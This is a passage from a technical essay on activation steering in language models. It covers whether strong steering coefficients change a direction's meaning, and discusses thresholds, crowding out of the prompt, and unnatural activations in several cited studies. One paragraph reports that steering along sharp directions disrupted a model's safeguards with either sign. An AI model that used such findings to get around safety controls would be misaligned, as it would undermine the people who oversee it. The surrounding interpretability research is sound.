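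The words the model produces at a strength of 200 are only weak evidence about the middle layers, though, because the steering direction alone largely determines the output there. Normalization also makes the vectors produced by very high coefficients similar, so going from 60 to 200 in the example with norm 20 barely changes the cosine. The later blocks could respond to the declining share of the original content, but they would then be responding to the whole vector rather than to one coefficient.

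A more basic problem with using extreme steering to look for bands is that training can teach a network to distinguish ranges of a coefficient only if inputs produce values in those ranges. Unusual behaviour at ten times the observed maximum therefore doesn't show that the network learned a second meaning there. A better experiment would move the coefficient in small steps between zero and the observed maximum. Templeton and colleagues typically had to go beyond that maximum to get interesting results, so their examples mostly don't cover the range where bands would be.

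Steering that pushes behaviour the wrong way can also look like a change of meaning. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how the effect of a small change to a steering vector curves as the change grows. Along "sharp" directions, where the curvature is greatest, steering pushed behaviour the wrong way at rates of 53% to 100%. In a test of whether steering could bypass a model's safeguards, sharp directions disrupted control with either sign. This suggests that a sharp direction doesn't simply have opposite meanings on its two sides, since reversing the sign should then have corrected the behaviour. Removing the sharp part of a steering vector reduced curvature by a median factor of four and hardly changed the vector, whose cosine with the original stayed above 0.974.

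### Thresholds and lost context

Thresholds certainly play some part, because a model eventually has to choose one word over another. In the "She felt" example, the joyful words together become more likely than "tired" at a strength of about 1.8. If the prompt makes "tired" 99% likely and the other two words proportionally less likely, the crossover moves to about 3.3. A band with a fixed meaning would stay at the same coefficient when the prompt changed. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the prompt, and they take this as a reason to adjust steering to each input.

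Lindsey's experiment also suggests a threshold, since weak injections went undetected. But a single threshold on the size of the disturbance can't explain the results, because some concepts went undetected at strengths that were enough for others. A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain them either, because the same injections at a strength of 2 did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

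Crowding out best explains the loss of relevance and coherence. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models often abandoned the user's request and wrote only about the steered behaviour. Their coherence scores averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for models given a written instruction instead. The same pattern appears when Claude fails to address the question under strong injections, and when output eventually stops depending on the prompt at all.

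Crowding out also predicts that steering will weaken unrelated abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests and found lower scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. The similar safe range for Anthropic's 29 latents is also consistent with crowding out, although the latents concerned related subjects and Anthropic expressed each latent's strength relative to its own maximum. Steering along random directions with the same change in length would be a stronger test.

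However, the damage from a larger coefficient depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared methods at increasing strengths in Qwen3.6-27B. Under uniform steering, prediction error rose further and coherence declined at high coefficients. With two methods that shifted activations in a more controlled way, prediction error for compassion fell as the coefficient grew.

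### Are the activations simply unnatural?

An activation can be unnatural even if no single coefficient is unusually high. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates latents for related places and ideas along with the one for the bridge, whereas clamping changes only one latent. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is why they needed such high values. Anthropic also warned that steering might create internal states that are "ungrammatical" to the model.

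Reports of injected thoughts give some support to this explanation. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete things. Their response to the disturbance was therefore partly independent of which concept was injected.

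But distance from normal activations does not fully explain detection. Random vectors should look at least as unnatural as concept vectors, yet Claude Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey suggests that any mechanism for detecting anomalies may cover only certain directions. It would also have to account for the prompt, because an activation that is normal in one context can be abnormal in another.

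Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the part of the activation outside the concept direction by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), keeping both the norm and the cosine with the concept fixed. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23%. The concept's share had not changed, so the size of that share can't be the only cause of damage. Rotations towards directions in which activations normally vary a lot raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, while rotations towards random directions raised it by 15% to 21%. The random rotations should have done more harm if unnaturalness were the main problem. Later layers may depend more on the directions that normally vary, though the comparison covers only two cases of each kind.

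Researchers could isolate the effect of unnatural activations by finding texts that naturally produce a high coefficient and steering other texts to the same coefficient and norm. If only the steered texts led to incoherent output, the coefficient itself could not be the cause, and adding the related latents at their natural values should restore some coherence. If new content appeared at the same coefficient in both groups, and disappeared when researchers lowered only that coefficient, it would be much more likely that the direction has a different meaning at high magnitude.
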